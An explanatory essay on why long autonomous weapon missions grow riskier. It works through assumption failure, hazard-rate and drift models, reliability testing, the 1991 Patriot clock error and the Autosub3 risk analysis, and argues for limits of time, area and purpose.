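# Why long autonomous missions become riskier, and how limits of time, area and intent can contain the risk

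## What does a person assume when sending out an autonomous system?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Many are simpler than the name suggests, such as a naval mine that explodes when a hull passes over it, or a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles. In each case, someone has judged in advance that anything that sets off the sensors within a given area and time will be a proper target. That judgement rests on assumptions about the place, the targets, the weapon and the purpose of the operation, and any of them can stop being true while the weapon is still running.

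The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, and the U.S. government define an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same way. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, defines it as a weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further input from an operator. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) adds that sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or electromagnetic signals, and that a match with a target profile triggers the strike. A target profile is a generalised pattern, such as the radar signature of a class of warship or the outline and speed of a type of military vehicle, so it does not identify an individual target. The matching may use artificial intelligence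 or something as simple as a pressure plate.

Writers define autonomous weapons differently, and so disagree about whether they already exist. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that they "generally do not exist". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, hold that they have existed for decades, citing anti-radar missiles among other examples. Their wider definition suits the question of duration better, because it includes old weapons whose behaviour over long periods people know something about.

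Activation is the moment after which the system needs no further human action to select and strike targets. It can come after launch. For example, an operator can fly a drone to its area by remote control with its weapons locked, then activate it on arrival. Mission duration is the time from activation until the system's authority to act ends or a human review renews it. So a drone that flies for ten hours after activation, with a proper review based on fresh information at hour five, has flown two five-hour missions.

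### Who can still step in

A false assumption can do more harm when nobody is able to correct it. Scharre sorted human control into three kinds. In semi-autonomous operation ("human in the loop"), the machine performs a task, then stops until a person approves the next step. In supervised operation ("human on the loop"), the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can halt it. In fully autonomous operation ("human out of the loop"), it carries on and nobody can watch it and intervene in time. American policy permits all three, though most autonomous weapons outside local defence need approval from senior officials. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that Pentagon officials and others often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive's actual standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

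When the machine must wait for approval, a person decides on a particular target shortly before the strike. Under supervision or full autonomy, the last human act the strike requires is activating the machine, which may happen hours earlier and applies to a class of targets and an area. According to the ICRC, users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

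A supervisor can narrow this gap but seldom close it. The signal takes time to arrive, and the person then needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do. Scharre calls the damage a system could do in that interval its damage potential, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. With no supervisor, the interval lasts until the mission ends or, in the extreme case, until the weapon runs out of ammunition.

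Even approval of a specific target can become outdated while the weapon is in flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. An operator did select a "specific target group", as the American directive requires for semi-autonomous weapons. But under the directive, a general class, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group, and a swarm that now searches for single tanks is doing something very close to searching for a class.

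The kind of control also depends on how people choose to run the weapon. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive says an operator makes the final decision on each strike. Human control can also end mid-flight. Wood and colleagues describe add-on modules from Ukrainian firms that continue the attack when jamming cuts the radio link.

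### A ten-hour search for radars

In an invented example, a commander sends a drone armed with four missiles to search a square of 20 km by 20 km for mobile radar vehicles. The commander activates it at 20:00, and its authority to strike ends ten hours later, at 06:00. The drone has no reliable radio link, so nobody can count on sending it a warning, correcting it or calling it back. Its target profile combines the signal of one type of air-defence radar with the outline of the truck that carries it. The operation is meant to let friendly aircraft cross the square towards the end of the night.

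In activating the drone, the commander assumes at least the following:

- Surroundings: no civilians will be close enough to a radar vehicle for a strike to harm them, no friendly unit will enter the square before morning, and the weather will stay within what the forecast promised.
- Targets: whatever in the square matches the profile is an enemy radar vehicle, the enemy is still using it, and it remains a lawful thing to attack.
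- Machine: the sensors work in the dark and the rain as they did in trials, the navigation keeps the drone inside the square, the clock ends the mission at 06:00, and the software behaves as it did in testing.
- Purpose: the aircraft are still coming, they still need those radars out of the way, and no ceasefire or change of orders has intervened.

These assumptions matter legally because of three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The commander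 has to satisfy all three rules before sending out this drone, for every strike it might make.

The surroundings change fastest. The commander's knowledge of the square comes from reconnaissance before 20:00. A truck doing 40 km/h crosses the square in half an hour, so every vehicle seen before launch may have left by midnight. Families flee at night along roads that were empty at dusk. The ICRC expects such changes to become more likely and larger as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes more fluid, and it considers the danger greatest in and around towns. The mission also changes its surroundings. After the first missile lands, medics may gather at the wreck, and the surviving radar crews have good reason to move, perhaps in among houses.

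Assumptions about targets can fail in two ways, because a target's appearance and its legal status can change separately. The radar vehicle in the commander's example has a comparatively stable status, because the ICRC counts military radars among the objects that are military objectives by nature. By contrast, a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a lawful target only while that use lasts, and a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or falling wounded. The radar vehicle's status could still change, since friendly troops might capture it or its crew might abandon it in such a state that destroying it gains nothing. Assumptions about its appearance are less reliable. The enemy can imitate the radar with a cheap transmitter or switch the real radars off. If the designers let the drone strike on outline alone, it could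 attack any truck of a similar shape. The ICRC warns of this danger with weapons that target repurposed utility trucks, because civilians may be fleeing in similar ones.

The person also assumes that the machine will work properly. The American directive lists many causes of failure, including coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Some faults exist at launch but only take effect under certain conditions. Others develop on the way, as when ice forms on a lens or the low light of dawn washes out an image. Navigation errors are especially serious because the limits on the mission depend on navigation. Suppose jamming blocks the satellite signal after one hour and the backup system drifts by a kilometre every hour from then on. At 06:00 the drone's computed position is nine kilometres off,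 nearly half the width of the square. The software could check the boundary all night and still let the drone attack a village well outside it. A faulty clock would undo the time limit in the same way. If a system goes on learning in use, its software also changes after the tests before launch, so those tests no longer fully apply. For this reason, the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful altogether.

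Technical discussions most easily leave out assumptions about purpose. Armies handle purpose through commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Here it might read: "Silence the radars in this square so that our aircraft can cross before dawn." A lieutenant who knew this intent and learned that the air raid was off would stop hunting radars, or at least ask. The drone would continue because autonomous systems, as Scharre puts it, do precisely what their programming tells them to do, and cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense. Before launch, someone must therefore turn any part of the intent that the drone is to respect into limits it can check.

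A mission's purpose can also lapse while every other assumption holds. At 03:00 the drone finds a real enemy radar in an empty field, identifies it correctly and destroys it, two hours after the two sides signed a ceasefire. No sensor failed and no civilian was near. Changes in the surroundings, the targets or the machine often leave some trace that a better instrument might detect, but a ceasefire can't be seen from the air. Less dramatic cases are probably more common, such as when the aircraft take another route or cross early and the rest of the search serves no purpose. The ICRC notes, in discussing proportionality, that the military advantage of destroying the same object changes with the wider course of the fighting. A strike that was lawful at eight in the evening can therefore be unlawful by morning if its purpose has lapsed.

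### How long real weapons run

Few weapons in service depend as heavily on assumptions as this drone does. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, automatic guns or missiles that shoot down incoming missiles at short range. The crew may leave such a system switched on for a long watch, but each engagement lasts seconds and an operator can cancel it. An incoming missile will not become a civilian object in flight, and the aim of protecting the ship is unlikely to change. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles defend against rockets and shells under similar conditions. The ICRC finds that militaries generally use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly where civilians are absent, often from a fixed position, and almost always under real-time supervision.

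Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into, stretch the interval from seconds to hours. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and it is the closest real weapon to the drone in the example. Russia fielded a newer one, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator where jamming has made radio control impossible. If those reports are right, a real weapon can now attack without a radio link, like the drone in the example.

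Naval mines are an extreme case. A mine can stay dangerous for years after the people who laid it have lost any means of supervising it, and over that time every group of assumptions can become false. Merchant ships return to the strait, and a ferry's hull may set off a fuse meant for a warship. The mooring cable rusts through and the mine drifts off. The war ends and the weapon no longer has a purpose. The ICRC treats mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The American directive, the main American policy on autonomy, excludes mines and so doesn't cover some of the longest missions.

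Newer designs may allow missions longer than hours but shorter than years. Wood and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to make deployments longer and more open-ended. They distinguish "last mile" autonomy, in which the weapon only completes an attack that people have already closely defined, from full mission autonomy, in which it receives a broad goal and plans its own attack. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, both uncrewed combat aircraft under development, are meant to have full autonomy across a range of tasks. The usual plan, though, is to fly such aircraft as wingmen under the direction of a human pilot, and a nearby pilot can at least notice when the purpose of the flight has changed.

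## Why does the chance of an unforeseen failure grow with time?

No one can foresee everything that could go wrong during the ten-hour radar hunt. The commander cannot estimate the chance of a particular unforeseen failure, but can still consider how the total chance of such failures depends on the mission's length. A longer mission allows more time for every kind of failure to occur, and sometimes each additional hour is also more dangerous than the one before. Engineers use two quantities to distinguish these effects.

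A failure here means any assumption becoming false, whether because a circuit burns out or because a family drives into the square. The cumulative risk is the chance that at least one failure has happened by a given time. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per hour at a given moment, provided no failure has happened yet. Cumulative risk can never fall, because a mission that has failed by hour five has also failed by hour six. The hazard rate can rise, stay flat or fall, and much of the argument about long missions depends on which it does.

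### When every hour is equally dangerous

Suppose the drone's computer reads its sensors K times an hour, and each reading has the same small chance p of setting off a failure, whatever came before. The chance of getting through one reading is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all the readings in t hours is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Kt times. For very small p this is almost exactly exp(−Kpt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The product Kp is the hazard rate per hour. With λ as its symbol, the cumulative risk is:

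1 − exp(−λt)

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derived the formula in this way at NASA for software that controls aircraft. They argue that software can be given a failure rate, even though code does not wear out and its faults are there from the first day, because it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from the outside world, which makes its errors unpredictable too. A longer mission brings more inputs that might trigger an unforeseen failure.

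With a failure rate of λ = 0.01 per hour, the cumulative risk is 9.5% at 10 hours, 18% at 20 and 63% at 100. It grows almost in proportion to time at first, then more slowly because fewer missions are left to fail.

If the failure rate is constant, the twentieth hour is no more dangerous than the first, and ten missions of ten hours carry the same total risk, 63%, as one mission of a hundred hours. Splitting a mission into shorter ones therefore reduces the risk only if someone does something useful between them, or if the rate is not constant.

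### When the rate falls

If the hazard rate changes over time, the formula stays the same except that the accumulated hazard, which is the rate summed over all the hours so far, replaces λt.

A loose connector or a wrongly entered coordinate usually causes trouble soon after take-off, so a drone that has flown for an hour has probably escaped both. The average failure rate of a group can also fall without any machine improving. If half the drones in a batch have a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour because of a bad component, and the other half have a rate of 0.001, the average at launch is about 0.05. Among the drones still working after ten hours it is 0.028, and after fifty hours it is 0.0017, because by then nearly all the bad ones have failed. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) proves that the average rate falls in this way whenever such a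 mixture is made up of units with constant rates, because the share of strong units among the survivors grows with time.

The low failure rate at hour fifty is less reassuring to a commander than to a factory inspector, because it applies only to drones that have survived that long, and without a radio link nobody knows whether a particular drone has. At launch, the chance that a drone from this batch fails within ten hours is 32%.

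Uncertainty about a single design works in the same way. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a system has an unknown design error, which gives it a rate of 0.02 failures per hour, or no error and a rate of zero. The average rate is 0.01, but the risk over 100 hours is 43%, compared with 63% for a system known to fail at the average rate. The risk is lower because there is a 50% chance that the system never fails. Over ten hours, the figures are 9.1% and 9.5%, so uncertainty about the rate barely lowers the risk of a mission of ordinary length. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (2014) examines this effect for systems that must go their whole working lives without an accident.

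### When conditions drift

The surroundings usually follow the opposite pattern. Someone has checked them just before launch, so at first they are probably close to what the commander assumed, and they differ more from those assumptions as time passes.

A simple model shows how different this is from a constant rate. Suppose trials have shown that the drone's heat sensor works when the air is within 5 degrees of a certain temperature, and the air is at exactly that temperature at launch. This range is the tested envelope, the conditions in which the system has been shown to work. After launch the temperature follows a random walk, moving up or down with equal chance at every moment. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from the starting temperature, is √t degrees after t hours, which is 1 degree after one hour, 2 after four and 4 after sixteen.

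A path that has touched the upper limit, +5, is as likely to end up above it as below it, so the chance of having touched it by hour t is twice the chance of being above it at hour t. Including the lower limit doubles this again, so the chance of having left the envelope is four times the chance of being above +5, minus a small correction for paths that touch both limits. At hour four, +5 is 2.5 standard deviations away, so the chance of being above it is 0.62% and the chance of having left the envelope is about 2.5%. At hour sixteen, +5 is only 1.25 standard deviations away, and the chance of having left the envelope is 42%.

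The table compares this with a constant hazard rate of 0.0063 per hour, which gives the same risk at hour four.

| Hours since launch | Cumulative risk at a constant rate | Chance of having left the envelope by drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 4.9% | 15% |
| 16 | 9.6% | 42% |
| 32 | 18% | 74% |

The hazard rate starts near zero, climbs, and levels off at about 5% per hour. Assuming a constant rate based on four-hour flights would therefore underestimate the risk of a sixteen-hour flight by a factor of more than four. One-hour flights would be almost useless for estimating the risk, since only about one in a million would leave the envelope.

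Once the drone leaves the envelope, nobody has evidence that it works, though it won't necessarily strike the wrong thing. The model is also crude. Real temperatures tend to return towards a seasonal average, which slows the later growth, but some other conditions move steadily in one direction. The backup navigation in the earlier example drifted by a kilometre every hour, so it will certainly cross any fixed margin, and one can calculate in advance when it will do so.

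The failure rate can also rise because ice builds up, batteries run down, or an enemy who has lost one radar vehicle starts working out what the drone responds to. Scharre calls the exploitation of a machine's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking", and an opponent needs time to observe the machine before attempting it.

### Area multiplies time

For events that depend on who enters the square, the size of the square matters as much as the length of the mission. Suppose that civilians enter any given square kilometre once every 10,000 hours on average, independently of one another. Over 400 square kilometres and ten hours, the expected number of arrivals is 0.0001 × 400 × 10 = 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. Halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number to 0.1 and the chance to 9.5%.

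When the danger is a stranger arriving, a commander who needs twice as many hours can therefore keep the same risk by searching half the area. A smaller area does not help with a drifting clock or an icing lens, which get worse with time regardless. If a system has no fixed boundary and its possible whereabouts spread outwards at a steady speed, the area would grow with the square of the time and the expected number of encounters with the cube.

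A civilian who arrives in the area can become a casualty only if they also come close to a strike or match the target profile. Arrivals are also not independent, because families flee together and along the same roads. For the same average number of people, this grouping makes an encounter less likely but worse when it happens.

### How long a failure goes unnoticed

The calculations so far treat every failure alike, whether it happens in the first hour or the last. The damage potential that Scharre described does distinguish between failures, because it depends on the time from failure to correction as well as the danger of the task. He calls that danger the "inherent hazard", which is separate from the hazard rate per hour. A drone with 2,000-pound bombs has a greater inherent hazard than one with a taser.

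He compared two anti-radar weapons that could, in principle, carry the same seeker, targeting software and size of warhead. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew launching it already knows or suspects is there. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same software fault made both weapons begin to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, a HARM could hit a friendly radar only if one happened to lie in its narrow field of view during those few minutes. The Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one, and a far larger area to search.

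A Harpy can destroy at most one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A drone that carries several missiles and returns to base could keep hitting wrong targets until its ammunition runs out, and Scharre thought such a drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours. He also considered the whole fleet, because identical machines run the same software. If fifty drones each had an independent 10% chance of failing, about five would fail, and a failure of all fifty would be practically impossible. If the 10% came from a shared fault that the same conditions triggered in every drone, there would be a 10% chance of losing control of all fifty at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a commander can plan for five failures far more easily than for fifty.

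The part of his argument that concerns time has a simple formula. Take a mission of T hours with a constant hazard rate, and suppose nobody notices a failure until the mission ends. At any moment t, the chance that the system has already failed is 1 − exp(−λt). Adding this chance up over all moments from 0 to T gives the expected number of hours spent in an unnoticed failed state:

T − (1 − exp(−λT))/λ

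When λT is small, this is roughly λT²/2. T is squared because doubling the mission's length roughly doubles the chance of a failure and also doubles the average time a failure lasts before anyone discovers it.

At a constant failure rate of λ = 0.01 per hour, a 20-hour mission spends an expected 1.87 hours in the failed state. Two 10-hour missions, with a full check between them that finds and repairs any failure, spend an expected 0.97 hours in total. The chance of at least one failure is 18% in both cases, because the check's only benefit at a constant rate is to end failures that have already happened.

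That value depends on the quality of the check. If the reviewer catches only half of the failures, the expected time is 1.42 hours, which achieves exactly half of the possible benefit. Scharre similarly says that human approval in general helps only when the operator has enough information to decide and is not approving as a formality.

A check can help more when conditions drift. If somebody brings the condition back to the middle of the envelope every four hours, for example by recalibrating the sensor for the new temperature, the chance of leaving the envelope within sixteen hours falls from 42% to under 10%. Only confirming that the condition is still inside the envelope helps less, because it may be just half a degree from the limit when the next four hours begin.

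The formula gives the expected hours in a failed state, which are best read as a measure of exposure rather than a count of victims. A drone with a broken target profile does no harm over empty desert, and one with four missiles can make at most four wrong strikes. The first wrong strike may also come within a minute of the failure, too soon for a check at the end of ten hours to prevent it. The formula is therefore most informative about systems that can keep doing damage for as long as they run.

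### Is failure inevitable?

Scharre went further and claimed that failures in complex systems are inevitable given enough time. He took the idea from normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out in his book *Normal Accidents*. According to Perrow, some systems are both complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Serious accidents in such systems are rare but "normal", because they arise from how the system is built.

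His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their pipe, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, while its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators were in the control room throughout, but they took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor, but no one had thought of the combination.

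The closed valve was there before the accident began, which suggests that longer missions are riskier partly because hidden faults have more time to accumulate. Suppose an accident requires two separate hidden faults at the same time, each of which develops independently at a rate of 0.01 per hour and stays unnoticed. The chance that both are present is 0.9% after 10 hours and 3.3% after 20, so doubling the time multiplies the risk by more than three and a half. The accident rate rises even though each fault develops at a constant rate. If Perrow is right that serious accidents usually need such coincidences, then long unattended missions are riskier than the constant-rate formula implies, and a check that clears single faults prevents accidents as well as shortening them.

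Perrow's critics doubt that accidents are inevitable. One school studies "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which run complex, tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents. Its members credit training, redundancy and the habit of reporting small errors. Critics also complain that Perrow gave no good way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident, and no time scale. The theory is hard to test if no accident-free period, however long, can count against it.

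Scharre's evidence partly supports the critics. Nuclear power and space flight have become safer since the 1970s, and he reports that NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero. But that took teams of engineers and a laborious process for about 500,000 lines of code, and the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million. At 0.1 errors per thousand lines, the low end of what he reports for rigorous testing, a program of that size would still contain about 2,000 errors.

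The critics' remedies also depend heavily on people who notice small deviations while the operation is running. A ground crew can do this before launch and after landing, but nobody is there to do it while the drone is over the square at three in the morning. Even a reader who agrees with the critics about aircraft carriers therefore has reason to take Perrow seriously about unattended drones.

Failure is inevitable, meaning that the cumulative risk approaches 100%, only if the accumulated hazard grows without limit. This happens with any constant hazard rate, however small, and with any rising rate, but it may not happen with a falling one. If a system's hazard rate starts at 0.01 per hour and shrinks by a factor of e every ten hours, its accumulated hazard never exceeds 0.1, so the chance that it ever fails is 9.5%. If the rate starts at the same level but falls more slowly, as 0.1/(10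 + t), the accumulated hazard has no upper limit and the system is certain to fail eventually, although the chance reaches 50% only after about 14 months. Over the first ten hours, the two systems have similar risks of 6.1% and 6.7%.

The kind of failure determines which of these real systems resemble. For software that engineers keep repairing, Bishop and Bloomfield, of the British consultancy Adelard, showed under fairly standard assumptions that the expected failure rate after t hours of use is at most N/(et), where N is the number of faults at the start. With 20 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is about 0.007 failures per hour. It falls in proportion to 1/t, as the second system's rate eventually does, so it cannot rule out an eventual failure. The improvement also comes from repairs between runs, which a drone in the air does not receive.

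A program might also contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggested treating evidence of good engineering practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection". If that probability is 90%, the software's contribution to cumulative risk can never exceed 10%. The risk from the surroundings has no such ceiling, because traffic, weather and front lines keep changing for as long as the mission lasts. Scharre's claim is therefore convincing for a mission as a whole but doubtful for its software alone.

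Even where failure is inevitable in the long run, that fact is mainly useful to a military that flies many missions, and is of limited use in judging a single flight. At a risk of 0.1% per mission, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand missions is 63%. Judging a particular ten-hour flight requires knowing whether its risk is nearer 0.1% or 40%, and failure could be inevitable in the long run with either figure.

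### What failure-free tests can show

Testing accounts for unforeseen failures better than analysis does, because testers count every failure, whatever its cause, and don't need a list of what might go wrong. They can use the constant-rate formula to work out how much they can conclude from a run with no failures.

If the true hazard rate is λ per hour, the chance of n hours without failure is exp(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3. A rate of 3/n or higher would therefore produce n failure-free hours at most one time in twenty, so testers who see no failures in n hours can give 3/n per hour as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failure-free hours, the bound is 0.01 per hour, which still allows a 9.5% risk of failure on a ten-hour mission. Lowering the bound for that mission to 1% takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, and lowering it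 to 0.1% takes about 30,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what someone with no initial opinion about the failure rate should expect after a run without failures. The chance of surviving another t hours is the length of the run divided by the sum of that length and t, so the system has a 50% chance of going without failure for as long again as it already has. After 3,000 hours without failure, this observer would put the risk of failure in the next ten hours at 0.33%. This is lower than the 1% from the rule of three because it is a best guess, while the rule of three gives a cautious upper bound.

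The further a reliability claim extends beyond the length of a test, the more it depends on beliefs from sources other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that someone who tests a system for only a thousand hours can claim it will probably run for a million only if they essentially believed that before the test began. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that appear most often are removed first. While testing one command and control system, engineers increased the total test time almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

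The most demanding reliability requirements would take impractically long to test. Butler and Finelli considered a failure chance of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with ten thousand. They also did not accept that redundancy gets around the problem. Designers might have several separately written programs vote, assuming that the programs fail independently. But in an experiment they cite, 27 versions of a program received a million test inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Butler and Finelli's own example, coincident failures are a thousand times more common than the designers assume, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely not produce one.

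Moderate reliability claims can be demonstrated, and no one demands a one-in-a-billion guarantee from a radar-hunting drone. The computerised protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by statistical testing, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2022) in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. They were responding to Daniels and Tudor (2022), who oppose statistical claims about software in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* and would rely on the aviation industry's software development standards, citing nearly 30 years of good experience. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive, but reply that it is itself statistical evidence and became available only after massive use, whereas a new system must be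 justified in advance.

As an example in that dispute, Daniels and Tudor imagine a system whose behaviour depends on the date, so that clean tests on some dates prove nothing about others. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook sampling mistake, since a proper test covers all the dates on which the system will run. Likewise, tests for a long mission must cover all the hours after launch during which the system will run. Under the drift model above, 300 flights of one hour each would almost certainly all stay inside the envelope. The rule of three would then give a bound of 0.01 per hour, and so at most 15% for a sixteen-hour mission, when the true figure is 42%. The error comes from assuming that the risk is the same in the sixteenth hour as in the first.

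Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure rate changes during a mission, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. If they only want to approve one particular length of mission, they can test less by flying the whole mission repeatedly and counting flights instead of hours. After 300 complete ten-hour flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is 1% per flight, however the rate changes during the flight. The test conditions must still match those of real use, which is hard to arrange when an enemy is looking for the conditions in which the drone fails. The result also covers only ten hours, so to approve an eleventh, the testers must either fly it or assume that it is like the first ten.

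## What does the record of long-running machines show?

During the Gulf War of 1991, the U.S. Army ran a Patriot air-defence battery continuously for more than 100 hours, although its designers had expected it to run for a few hours in one place. On 25 February the battery, which was guarding the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, no Patriot was launched, and the strike also wounded 97 people.

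### The Patriot's clock

The cause was a rounding error that grew with every hour the system ran. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the U.S. General Accounting Office, traces the error through the software.

When the Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should be when the radar next looks. The computer then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

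The system's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up and stored them as a whole number, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To use this number in the prediction, the computer had to convert it into seconds with a fractional part, and it had only 24 bits for the result. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the conversion cut off a tiny part of every tenth. The loss came to about one second in twelve days. Near start-up this was negligible, but the computer applied it to the whole time since start-up, so the error kept growing. The gate moved off target by roughly the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's figures correspond to a target moving at about two kilometres per second:

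| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After 8 hours the gate had shifted by 20%. After about 20 hours the shift reached 50%, which put the Scud outside the gate, and the Patriot could no longer track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

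The error mattered less for the Patriot's original targets, Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A Scud flies at about Mach 5, so the same clock error moved the gate two and a half times as far. The original plan was also for batteries to move often to avoid detection, but in the Gulf they mostly stayed in permanent positions. The assumptions about the targets and the length of the mission had both failed, and their effects multiplied.

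On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed the 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, so they thought the Israeli case was unusual. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate when the Patriot would fail, although the calculation was simple. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. They presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

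A crew operated the battery throughout and could have set the clock back to zero in 60 to 90 seconds by switching the battery off and on again. But nobody had told them that the limit was 20 hours, so their presence did not help. American units also had few means of discovering the limit themselves, because their commanders, unlike the Israelis, had declined to attach data recorders for fear of causing a shutdown.

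Against a Scud, the danger of this failure rose from slight to near certain within a day, whereas the earlier formulas assumed a constant hazard rate. Every Patriot with the same software had the same fault. The designers had assumed short missions, but no one turned that assumption into an operational constraint, a limit that the crew or the machine could check.

### A submarine under the ice

Engineers at Britain's National Oceanography Centre have estimated how risk changes over the course of a mission. Their uncrewed submarine Autosub3 is 6.7 metres long and can travel 400 km by itself. It cannot surface under an ice shelf, so a fault that would be minor in open water may lead to the loss of the vehicle. The centre had already lost Autosub3's predecessor, Autosub2, under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

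Autosub3 had suffered many faults but had never been lost, so there were no losses to count. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) used expert judgment instead in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*. They gave eight specialists a list of 63 past faults and incidents and asked how likely each one was to lead to the loss of the vehicle.

The experts disagreed widely. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports that, for the same faults under an ice shelf, one expert's average answer was 7% and another's was 39%. In open water, the averages ranged from 0.2% to 7%. The engineers sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a separate model for each group instead of merging their views.

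Each model produced a survival curve, which shows the estimated chance that the vehicle is still safe after a given distance. The engineers adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for survival data. Normally, if one of 20 units still running fails, the curve drops by a twentieth of its height. The engineers multiplied that drop by the chance that the fault would have meant losing the vehicle, so a fault with a 60% chance of loss lowers the curve by 3%.

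On the optimists' curve for ice shelves, the chance of survival falls by about ten percentage points in the first 30 km, which take roughly five hours, and by only two points in the next 70 km. The danger per kilometre is about ten times greater at the start, whereas it rises over time when conditions drift. Some of the faults on the list were there at launch. Badly crimped joints in the wiring probably explain one aborted mission, and on another the vehicle went out of control because engineers had removed an instrument. Other faults took longer to appear. One control surface jammed 2 days and 20 hours into a mission, after water got into the mechanism that moved it.

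The estimates directly affected an expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. The centre's director would accept at most a 10% risk of losing the vehicle for a minimum programme of three missions in open water and three under the ice, each 60 km long. The limit was 20% for a larger programme that added three 120 km missions under the ice. The first estimates of this risk were 26% to 56% for the smaller programme and 53% to 86% for the larger.

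The engineers then redesigned a part that had failed and removed its faults from the data, which assumes that the new part works and has no new faults. They also decided to monitor the vehicle for the first 28 km in the smaller programme, or 43 km in the larger, before committing it to the ice. By their calculation, these measures brought the risk within the director's limits. Monitoring reduced the calculated risk so much because, in the model, most of the danger came at the start, when the ship could still recover the vehicle.

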